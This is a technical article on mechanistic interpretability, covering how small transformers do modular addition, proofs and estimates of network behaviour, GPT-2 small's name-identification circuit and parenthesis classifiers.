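| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
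| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The wrong answers with the highest totals are 11 and 43, each 16 away from 27. Their totals are only about half that of the right answer.

The identities contain products such as cos(wa) cos(wb), which a layer cannot compute if it only adds up its inputs. An attention head can, because its output is a copied vector multiplied by an attention weight, and both depend on the input. In this network, the attention each head pays to a is roughly

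0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

for a single frequency. In two of the four heads, the copied vector consists mostly of waves of that same frequency, so the multiplication gives the products the identities need. The other two heads mainly strengthen the waves that come from the embedding, the table of vectors for the input tokens. The MLP also contributes, and 433 of its 512 neurons closely follow a combination of such products at one frequency.

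### Evidence from weights and ablations

Nanda and colleagues found these waves using the Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 distinct frequencies are strong in the embedding, and five of them reappear in later layers. The weights from the MLP to the logits consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. When the researchers measured the MLP's activity along the ten matching directions, the cosines and sines of a + b explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance.

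The researchers also intervened on the network to test whether it relies on these waves, which a good fit alone can't prove. They measured the loss, a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activity raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. Removing everything except the ten directions halved the original loss. Friedman and colleagues' simplified bracket models departed from the originals on new patterns, but this simplified network did slightly better than the original. The parts the account leaves out therefore seem to be mostly noise.

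The formula for the logits has only five fitted weights, yet it explains 95 per cent of the variance in the network's roughly 1.4 million logits, one for each pair and each possible answer. When the researchers replaced the network's logits with the formula's values, the loss on the test pairs fell to about a fifth of its original value.

Four more networks with the same design but different random starts learned the same algorithm, with three or four frequencies each. The frequencies differed between networks, so someone who knows the algorithm still has to find them in each new one. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures rather than tokens. The generator also turns the numbers into periodic features and combines these using trigonometric identities.

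### Pairs outside the training data

The formula is the same whether or not a pair was in the training data, so the account implies that the network will add untrained pairs as accurately as trained ones. It does, but as with the max networks, correct answers are a weak test of the account.

The account is more useful for the period before the jump in test accuracy. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network got the training pairs right and still failed on the test pairs, so its outputs gave no sign of a change. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the logits at different points in training and measured the loss on the training pairs. Removing them should hardly affect a memorised table, which would be spread over all frequencies, but it should greatly increase the loss of a network that adds by angles. The loss measured this way rose steadily from about pass 1,400,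 so the new algorithm was already replacing the table. The jump came only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, removed what was left of the table.

Someone who looked inside the network at pass 9,000 would therefore have had good reason to expect that it would soon correctly add pairs it was still getting wrong. This is evidence that knowing a network's algorithm can help predict its behaviour on untrained inputs. But the researchers identified the five frequencies from the finished network, which an observer at pass 9,000 would not have had. They suggest that testing all 56 frequencies and taking the largest effect could avoid this problem. They also cannot predict when the jump will come.

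Other researchers have used the account to change the training. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) predicts that a network with less freedom to do anything except add by angles will skip the long memorisation phase. The paper tests this by restricting the network's design in two ways. It reports faster learning on addition, then tests the same changes on multiplication modulo 113.

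### A second algorithm with the same answers

A network can add correctly without using this algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One kind had ordinary attention and learned roughly the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. In the other kind, they fixed the attention so that a and b always got equal weight. Its heads can't multiply a wave of a by a wave of b, and can only average the two points on the circle. For a modulus p, the midpoint is

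cos(πk(a − b)/p) × ( cos(πk(a + b)/p), sin(πk(a + b)/p) )

The part in brackets is a direction, with half the angle of a + b. The factor in front gives the distance from the centre, and if it is negative the midpoint lies in the opposite direction. The MLP then doubles the angle. Opposite directions become the same direction when their angles are doubled, so the sign no longer matters, and the logits are

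logit of c = Σ over k of |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the Pizza, because the midpoints lie inside the circle and each answer has its own pair of slices.

The absolute value is necessary because adding p to a gives the same number modulo p but, for odd k, reverses the sign of cos(πk(a − b)/p). Without the absolute value, the formula would give different results for the same pair.

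The new factor is 1 when a = b and close to 0 when a and b lie almost opposite each other on the circle. One of the Pizza networks had three main circles, with k = 17, 3 and 44. For 40 + 14 = 54, the three factors are 0.03, 0.53 and 0.34. For 27 + 27 = 54, all three are 1. If the circles count equally, the right answer's logit should be more than three times as high for 27 + 27 as for 40 + 14, while a Clock network should give both sums the same logit. Unlike many rules that fit the same training data, these two algorithms also agree on every other pair, so their answers alone can't distinguish them.

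To test this, Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's logit varied among pairs with the same difference a − b, then divided this by its variation over all pairs. A Pizza network should have a low ratio, because its logits depend strongly on the difference. The ratio was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

They then reduced the embedding to a single circle. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two inputs, as the Pizza formula implies, and to 32.8 per cent overall. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variance in all the fixed-attention network's logits, against about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. With three circles, the fixed-attention network reached 91.4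 per cent accuracy and the ordinary one 100 per cent.

The Pizza account made a specific, risky prediction about which pairs would fail, and the prediction was correct. But the failures occurred in a network that the researchers had altered. The intact network uses several circles together, and a pair that is weak on one is usually stronger on another.

Which algorithm a network learns depends on details of its design. As Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the attention from fixed to ordinary, networks switched sharply between Pizza and Clock, at a point that also depended on their width. Some learned neither, and arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these different circuits all implement a single, more abstract algorithm. That may be right, but predicting which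 pairs have weak signals requires the more specific description.

Even the Pizza formula was incomplete. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) fitted both formulas to the complete logits of a fixed-attention network. The Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance and the Pizza formula only 86 per cent, although the network's attention heads could not perform the Clock's multiplication.

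The reason is that most neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one. This adds to the logits a term proportional to

−cos(2πk(a − b)/p) × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

When a and b lie opposite each other, the main signal vanishes, but −cos(2πk(a − b)/p) is then close to 1, so the second frequency still supports the right answer. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the extra circles in the embedding but thought they did not significantly affect the final predictions. Someone who relied on the original Pizza account would therefore have expected weaker signals for pairs like 40 + 14 than these networks produce.

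### Turning an account into a guarantee

All these tests measured the network's behaviour by running it on pairs of numbers. Researchers can run every pair for modular addition, but they can't run every input for larger networks, so they would like to use an account of the algorithm to prove something about all of them, as Gross and colleagues did for the max networks.

Their proofs start by reducing the number of cases. An attention head outputs a weighted average, so if the network gets certain simpler sequences right, it must also get a sequence that mixes them right. For 12, 50, 8, 31, it is enough to check sequences that contain the 50, the final 31 and at most one other number from the original, such as 12, 50, 12, 31. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. This proof guarantees the 95 per cent accuracy mentioned earlier.

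Proofs that require less computation also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number. They group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the one that would most hurt the correct answer's score. Wherever the explanation doesn't specify a value, the proof assumes the worst possible one. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of sequences on which the correct answer still scores highest under these assumptions.

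The guarantee therefore measures the account as well as the network. Gross and colleagues compared the 151 max networks using proofs of the same length. The closer a network's attention came to depending on size alone, as it should under the account, the higher the guarantee tended to be. They also counted how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network completely, given the account. That count fell from about 2³⁰ for brute force to about 2¹⁴ for the 95 per cent proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general test for mechanistic accounts because they reward both accuracy and simplicity.

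When a calculation contains many small errors, a worst-case bound can be much larger than the real error. If there are 100 errors of 0.01 each with random signs, the total will typically be about 0.1, but a proof that assumes the worst case has to allow for 1. In the max networks, the size pattern in the attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, so ignoring the rest adds almost no error. But computing these scores takes several large matrix multiplications. When Gross and colleagues tried to save work by simplifying each matrix separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why errors cancel.

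Yip and colleagues took the method to modular addition, where the MLP was the obstacle. Earlier work had shown what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but to confirm that it doubled the angles researchers had to run it on every pair. Yip and colleagues explain the doubling by an integral. Let s be half the angle of a + b and t the angle of c. Then

∫ from −π to π of ReLU(cos(s + φ)) × cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t)

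where ReLU, the operation each neuron carries out, replaces negative values by 0. The right-hand side is the logit the algorithm needs, apart from the Pizza factor. Each neuron has its own value of φ, and these values are spread fairly evenly around the circle. The neurons therefore act like the thin rectangles that students use to approximate the area under a curve.

For the main network's four frequencies, running every pair showed that the approximation had errors of 3 to 5 per cent. A proof that uses only the weights gives upper bounds of 48 to 70 per cent. It needs much less computation, which grows with the number of weights rather than with the number of pairs times the size of the MLP, but its bounds are more than ten times the measured errors. The proof assumes that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere and that errors never cancel, whereas in the real network an excess in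 one place partly offsets a deficit next to it. The account also doesn't fit every network. Of the 151 that Yip and colleagues trained, 100 had the expected match between input and output frequencies in all their neurons.

With 59 numbers there are only 3,481 pairs, so we can learn how these networks behave without a proof by running them on every pair. A proof tests whether an explanation of the network is good enough to replace running it, and for this MLP the explanation is only a rough substitute.

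### A dispute over group networks

Proofs have also helped with a disagreement that ablations could not settle, about networks that learn to combine the members of a mathematical group. A group is a set with a reversible rule for combining any two members into a third. One example is modular addition. Another is the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, which are combined by carrying out one rearrangement after another.

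Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the Clock to such groups. They proposed that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and gives the highest score to the answer whose matrix matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same networks and proposed instead that neurons sort rearrangements into classes, such as all those that move the second object to the fourth place. If the result is outside a neuron's class, the neuron raises the scores of all the answers outside that class.

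Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but do not explain how the neurons work together. In the simplest circuit they found, the network represents the five objects as five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, and rearranging the objects rearranges the points. The circuit has neurons for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. When their outputs are added together, the score of an answer depends only on how it differs from the right one, whichever two rearrangements the network is combining.

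The symmetry makes a short proof possible. Wu and colleagues build an idealised network that follows their account exactly, and run it on a single pair. If it answers that pair correctly, it answers all 14,400 pairs correctly by the same margin. Then they calculate how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones. Wherever this distance is smaller than the margin, the real network must also be correct.

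They tried this on 100 networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every pair. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. A proof based on the classes of Stander and colleagues guaranteed nothing for any network.

In many of the networks without a guarantee, Wu and colleagues found that the structure differed from their account. For example, neurons for some pairs of points were missing. All 100 networks, including these, had the properties that the two earlier accounts describe, so checking for those properties could not have revealed the difference. The new account also explains why networks learn one set of four-dimensional matrices more often than another of the same size. The more common set needs at least 25 neurons, compared with at least 100 for the other.

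Stander and colleagues had supported their account with interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network for which the account could not be true, and the results still agreed with it. Interventions can therefore appear to support a wrong account. A proof that gives a high guarantee is much stronger evidence, because the guarantee holds for every input. A failed proof is weaker evidence, because researchers have to decide how to turn an informal account into a calculation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made the class-based proof more pessimistic than necessary.

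### Estimates without running the network

If worst-case assumptions ruin the guarantees, one option is to give up certainty and estimate what the network will probably do. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that also funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has made this its main goal. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC aims to estimate any network's average output from the network's structure at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

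ARC calls such estimates mechanistic, and they differ from sampling in the reasoning behind them. Suppose a network returns 1 on a hundred tested inputs. Someone who uses sampling will assume the tested inputs are typical and estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimate can't rely on that assumption. If the only known argument about the network's structure leads to an average of 0, the estimate has to stay close to 0 until someone finds a reason in the weights why the other inputs should also give 1.

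Knowing the structure helps most with rare events. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so finding the catastrophe by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew the structure could estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

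Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, met the standard for one kind of network, MLPs with random weights. If the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the value that reaches a neuron in the first layer is also normal, with a variance σ² equal to the sum of the neuron's squared weights. The neuron's average output after the ReLU is then

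σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

which anyone can calculate from the weights without running the network. In later layers the values are no longer exactly normal or independent. The algorithm therefore passes on a description of their distribution from layer to layer, made up of averages, covariances and, for more accuracy, measures of how far the distribution departs from normal.

Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an average error of ε in a network with n neurons per layer. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to only n/ε², provided the required error is small enough and the number of layers stays fixed. The proof covers networks whose neurons compute polynomials, but the method also worked with ReLU in experiments. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in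 some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation.

The algorithm did even better on rare events. Sampling with N runs gives almost no information about events with a probability far below 1/N. ARC reports in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) that, with similar compute, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error of under 30 per cent. A forecaster with enough compute for a million runs could thus sometimes estimate the probability of an event that happens once in 100 million inputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) explains that ARC wants to use this to estimate how often an AI model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

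These forecasts concern averages and probabilities over many inputs, unlike "the network will answer 27", which predicts the output for a particular input. They also don't require anyone to understand the network. ARC expects that the explanations behind its estimates may be as large as the networks themselves and just as hard for people to read, but an algorithm must be able to use them.

So far the method requires random weights. Training creates specific patterns that the algorithm would have to track, and ARC regards this as the much harder part of the problem. To make progress on it, ARC published *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 weights each. One family of these networks finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers discuss three networks from this family and fully understand the smallest, but not the largest, which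 has 432 weights. *AlgZoo* says that a mechanistic estimate that merely matched random sampling for the largest network would be "a major research breakthrough".

The modular addition network has roughly 227,000 weights, about 500 times as many as ARC's network for finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC's standard for an explanation is stricter than the one Nanda and colleagues applied, so the two cases aren't directly comparable. But size is clearly not the only thing that makes a network hard to explain. Modular addition has a symmetry that forces most of the network's weights into a few repeating waves, while ARC's network has no such pattern.

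## How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Researchers could run the modular addition networks on every possible input, but they can check an account of a language model only on samples. The best-known such account concerns GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 with about 124 million weights, more than 500 times as many as the addition network. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how the model completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...".

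The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so the task is called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the other name's. It averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of prompts. Below, "Mary" stands for the right answer and "John" for the person who gives something, whatever names the prompt contains.

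### From the repeated name to the answer

Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-2 small finds the names in the text, drops any name that occurs more than once, and outputs the one that remains. Their circuit for this algorithm contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Researchers number heads by layer and by place within the layer, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

The process starts at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads, such as 3.0, attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads get the same information less directly. An earlier head marks "went" as the word after "John", and this mark leads the induction heads to attend from the second "John" to "went".

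The next steps take place at the final "to", where the model produces the answer. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and pick up what the earlier heads recorded there. Three name mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, each attend to a name earlier in the text and raise that name's logit. The output of the S-inhibition heads steers them away from John, so they put 59 per cent of their attention on Mary on average.

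Two negative name movers instead lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong. The circuit also includes eight backup name movers, which take over the copying if someone removes the regular ones.

The S-inhibition heads pass on two pieces of information about John, his name and the position where he first appeared. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' output with output from altered prompts, and found that

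logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

Here P is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it points to Mary's position. T is 1 if the name information is correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name and −1 if it concerns Mary. Position matters more than twice as much as the name, which the one-sentence algorithm leaves out.

### Evidence from path patching and ablation

Wang and colleagues found the circuit with an intervention they call path patching, which tests whether one part of a model directly affects another. They ran the model on a prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice. Then they reran the original prompt, but replaced one head's output with its value from the other version. They made the replacement only on paths that reach a chosen target without going through another head. If the logit difference fell, those paths carried information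 the model was using.

They started at the logits and worked backwards. Only a few heads in the last layers, including the three name movers, had a large direct effect on the logits. Next they looked for heads that affect where the name movers attend, and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching these made the name movers attend more to John. They then searched one step further back in the same way and found the duplicate-token and induction heads. A separate test showed that the name movers copy names in general. The name they attended to was among their top five outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

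To test the whole circuit, "Interpretability in the Wild" replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average over prompts with three unrelated names. The remaining 26 heads kept 87 per cent of the logit difference. The MLPs stayed on throughout, and the account doesn't explain what they do, even though the model prefers John if all of them after the first layer are removed.

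Ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent, so someone using this test alone would have concluded that they hardly matter. *Copy Suppression* (2023) explains that when the name movers are gone, the backup heads attend more to names and the negative heads attend less. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that the direct contribution of one backup head, 10.6, to the logit difference rose from 0.07 to 0.21. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this compensation comes from heads that already counteract each other in the intact model, rather than from a mechanism that appears only after damage.

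Wang and colleagues also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model to see if the two would still agree. The two agreed for most sets of heads, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The model can evidently do the task in ways that the circuit omits.

### Repeating the other name

The algorithm depends on John being the only name that occurs twice. If Mary occurs twice as well, dropping every repeated name leaves nothing to output, and the S-inhibition heads have two names to suppress. The account therefore predicts that the model will make many more mistakes. This prediction is risky because a model following a simple grammatical rule, "output the name that isn't the subject of the last clause", would do as well as before.

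Wang and colleagues tested it by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. As a control, they added the same sentences about John, so the prompts were equally long but mentioned Mary only once.

| Prompt | Average logit difference | Model prefers John |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

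The error rate rose more than thirtyfold when Mary was repeated and fell slightly when John was, so prompt length can't explain the result. The researchers had used their knowledge of the circuit to find a weakness on inputs unlike any they had studied. They concede that the prompts are simple enough that someone could have found them without knowing the circuit.

The prediction was much less accurate about the size of the effect. If no name remained and the model chose at random, it would be right half the time, but it was right on about three-quarters of the prompts. The algorithm also doesn't predict which prompts will fail, so knowing it would not help a forecaster do better than always answering "Mary", which would have been right 77 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", but said they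 did not fully understand what the model was doing.

Larger models don't have this weakness. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested models on similar prompts with an added clause about Mary talking on the phone. GPT-2 small gave the right name for 68.4 per cent of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 99.8 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for all of them.

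### A circuit that does better than its model

Wang and colleagues had run only the full model on these prompts. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ran the circuit. They wrote 200 prompts with one extra sentence about Mary (DoubleIO) and 200 with two (TripleIO). The stated algorithm should fail on both sets. The table shows the average logit differences.

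| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model's preference for Mary weakened with each repetition, but a logit difference of 2.12 still makes Mary about eight times as probable as John. The original circuit's preference hardly weakened, and it almost always chose the right name. So the circuit no longer matched the model, and it also solved prompts for which its supposed algorithm gives no answer.

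Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers test circuits, which is to fix everything outside the circuit at its average. In the original prompts, John is the only repeated name, so the circuit includes the path from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but no such path for Mary. When a DoubleIO prompt also repeats "Mary", that repetition therefore has no effect on the duplicate-token heads, and the circuit suppresses only John. In the full model, which doesn't have this restriction, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", whereas in the circuit the same head attends more than twice as much to "John".

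If this explanation is right, restoring the missing paths should make the circuit worse at the task and more like the model. The circuit already had 110 connections. For DoubleIO, Nainani and colleagues added ten from the second "Mary", and for TripleIO they added twenty. The logit difference fell to 77 per cent of the full model's on DoubleIO and 79 per cent on TripleIO. They did not need to add any heads, and they conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well.

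That conclusion is reasonable for the heads, but it would not have helped anyone predict the model's answers, because the researchers chose the extra connections after examining how the model handled the new prompts. Someone with only the original circuit could have run it and wrongly predicted almost no errors, or read its description and wrongly predicted that the model would have no answer.

The mismatch also exposes an ambiguity in how researchers use the word "faithfulness". *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, separates how well a circuit does the task from how closely it matches the full model. Only closeness matters for predicting the model. On TripleIO, the original circuit's logit difference is 2.6 times the model's, so the circuit does the task very well but is a poor match for the model.

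### Why the description fails when the parts are right

In the original prompts, John occurs twice, more often than any other name, and is also the name mentioned last. "Suppress the repeated name" is therefore one of several descriptions that fit what the S-inhibition heads do. These descriptions make different predictions only when the prompts change.

| Rule | Original | Extra John | One extra Mary | Two extra Marys |
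|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every repeated name | Mary | Mary | No answer | No answer |
| Drop the most frequent name | Mary | Mary | Tie | John |
| Drop the last name mentioned | Mary | Mary | Mary | Mary |

GPT-2 small doesn't follow any of these rules. It still favors Mary on average, which rules out the second rule, but it becomes less reliable each time the text repeats her name, which the third can't explain. Path patching and ablation could not have distinguished the rules, because all three give the same answer on the original prompts. These experiments show that a head matters and what information passes through it, but describing its function requires a further inference.

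All three rules also treat suppression as all or nothing, whereas the heads add to and subtract from a score. On DoubleIO prompts, S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attend mainly to the second "John" while head 8.6 divides its attention, so the suppression of Mary only partly offsets the suppression of John. If the two were equally strong, the formula suggests they would roughly cancel, leaving a logit difference near 0. The measured values were 1.23 in one study and 2.12 in the other. Predicting such a number requires knowing how each head divides its attention between two repeated names, which can't be learned from prompts with only one repeated name.

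Other work also suggests that identifying the important parts reveals little about what they do. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) finds that part of the name circuit carries out a more general procedure for copying from a list of options. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits made of whole heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit.

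### Mistakes on ordinary prompts

Even on prompts of the original kind, the circuit usually fails to reproduce the model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, collected 884 mistakes from 100,000 prompts. The circuit made the same mistake as the model in only 15.2 per cent of these cases, though it gave the same answer 99.5 per cent of the time when the model was right. As with the max networks, overall agreement is high mostly because both are nearly always right. Circuits found by automated methods also missed most of the mistakes, reproducing at most 41.7 per cent under the same kind of ablation.

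To find out what was missing, Zhang and colleagues restored the outputs of omitted heads at 63 combinations of head and position. They then tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The larger circuit reproduced 75 per cent of these mistakes, compared with 14 per cent for the original circuit and between 17 and 41 per cent for circuits with random additions of the same structure. On the other prompts, the larger circuit's agreement with the model was only 0.4 percentage points lower than the original circuit's.

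Much of the missing information came from the object that John gives to Mary. In one test, the researchers took the 137 mistakes that the larger circuit had newly reproduced. They replaced what the added heads read from the object, such as "bone", with what the heads would have read from "snack", and the circuit switched to the right name in 107 cases. The researchers don't know which property of the object matters, but the rule "drop the repeated name" gives no reason to expect the object to affect the answer.

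### Other templates

Even on the original prompts, GPT-2 small may use different procedures for the half that mention Mary first and the half that mention John first. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two groups by name order. Name mover 9.9 is active in both groups but receives different signals. When Mary comes second, four heads mark her name as the second item in a pair, and 9.9 uses that mark to find the name. When she comes first, 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so their wording is only suggestive. In another model, Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by template wording instead.

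Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. Their versions of the name task included prompts with three people, in the passive voice, and with letters instead of names. For each version, they found a circuit using 600 prompts, then ran it on 200 prompts from a different version. They compared seven pairs of versions in GPT-2 small. In six pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other version's prompts, and in the seventh, neither circuit did.

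Across four tasks and three models, 43 of 136 pairs transferred in both directions, 86 in one and 7 in neither. These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, since any loss greater than sampling noise counted as a failure. Transfer in only one direction may also mean that one circuit contains most of the other. Results also depended on the task. When the task was to complete a repeated sequence, all nine pairs transferred in both directions.

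Different circuits may carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, changing only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits had different connections but worked well on one another's prompts, and in the four larger models a shared core recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports that one automated method found a set of 15 components for the name task that passed its faithfulness tests but included none of the heads in the published circuit. Comparing lists of parts is therefore a poor way to tell whether a model has changed its procedure. Testing a circuit on new prompts is more useful for prediction, because it measures whether the circuit still matches the model.

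Results also vary for subject–verb agreement, where the model chooses between forms such as "is" and "are". *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that GPT-2 small relies on different circuits for different templates. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a more robust agreement circuit. On a measure of how well the circuit works alone, it scored 83 per cent on its original template and between 81 and 88 per cent after most changes to the template. It also worked with new subjects and verbs. The exception was an adverb placed just before the verb. An adverb doesn't affect which verb form is correct, so someone who knew only that the circuit matches the verb to its subject would have had no reason to expect this problem.

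## Parenthesis classifiers that agree in training and disagree afterwards

Anyone who knows the right answers can predict an accurate model fairly well without looking inside it, which made several of the tests above weak. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by training 270 small transformers on data that two rules fit equally well. All the transformers classified familiar examples almost perfectly but disagreed about new ones, and knowing the task doesn't help predict which rule a particular transformer will follow.

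### Two rules for one training set

Each transformer reads a string of parentheses and labels it true or false. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. Under the nested rule, every closing parenthesis must also have an earlier opening one to match. Let the depth at position j be

d(j) = opening parentheses up to j − closing parentheses up to j

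A string of length n has equal counts if d(n) = 0. It is nested if, in addition, d(j) is never negative. The depths in "())(" are 1, 0, −1 and 0, so this string has equal counts but isn't nested.

Some of the trained models used a cruder rule on new strings. Li and colleagues call this rule first-symbol, and it labels any string that begins with an opening parenthesis as true.

| String | Equal-count | Nested | First-symbol | Kind of string |
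|---|---|---|---|---|
| `()` | True | True | True | Familiar |
| `(()` | False | False | True | Familiar |
| `)(` | True | False | False | New |
| `())(` | True | False | True | New |

The strings in the study all have even lengths of up to 40, so "(()" stands in for longer ones such as "((()". Half of the 200,000 training strings were nested and half had unequal counts. None had equal counts without being nested, so the equal-count and nested rules agree on all the training data. The test used 1,000 strings of this missing kind, which the equal-count rule labels true and the nested rule labels false. The share that a model labels false therefore shows which rule it is closer to.

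The transformers had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay. For each of these 18 settings, Li and colleagues trained 15 models that differed only in their initial weights and the order of the training data. All 270 reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings.

On the new strings, 61 of the 90 one-layer models labelled everything true, as the equal-count rule requires, and another 18 followed the first-symbol rule. Two-layer models mostly leaned towards the nested rule, and three-layer models varied the most. Only 28 of the 270 models labelled at least 90 per cent of the new strings false, and only three labelled all of them false, as the nested rule requires. In the most extreme cases, changing only the random choice of initial weights or data order changed the share of strings labelled false by more than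 90 percentage points.

The first-symbol models are the crude-shortcut models mentioned earlier. Their rule would be right only about 75 per cent of the time on familiar strings, since all nested strings begin with an opening parenthesis but so do half of the others. These models classified familiar strings almost perfectly, so they must have been using something else on those strings. Li and colleagues think the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the models learned to override it only on familiar strings. Copies of the models saved during training show that many one-layer models seem to have gone through a first-symbol phase, which supports this explanation. The shortcut remained at the end of training only in models trained without weight decay.

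### Heads that track depth

The models answer at a special end-of-string token, so Li and colleagues looked at where each attention head attends from that token. A head tracks depth on a string if some threshold t separates its attention to positions with negative depth from its attention to all the others, so that every position in one group gets at least t and every position in the other gets less. The researchers call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contain both kinds of position. Nested strings have no negative depths, so among the familiar strings only those with unequal counts can be used to identify such a head.

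Nearly all the hierarchical heads were one of two types. A negative-depth detector always attends more to positions with negative depth. A sign-matching head does so only if the string ends at a negative depth, and otherwise attends more to positions with depth zero or above. The string "))((((", for example, has depths −1, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so a detector attends mainly to the first three symbols and a sign-matching head to the last three. For "()))", which ends at −2, both attend mainly to the last two symbols.

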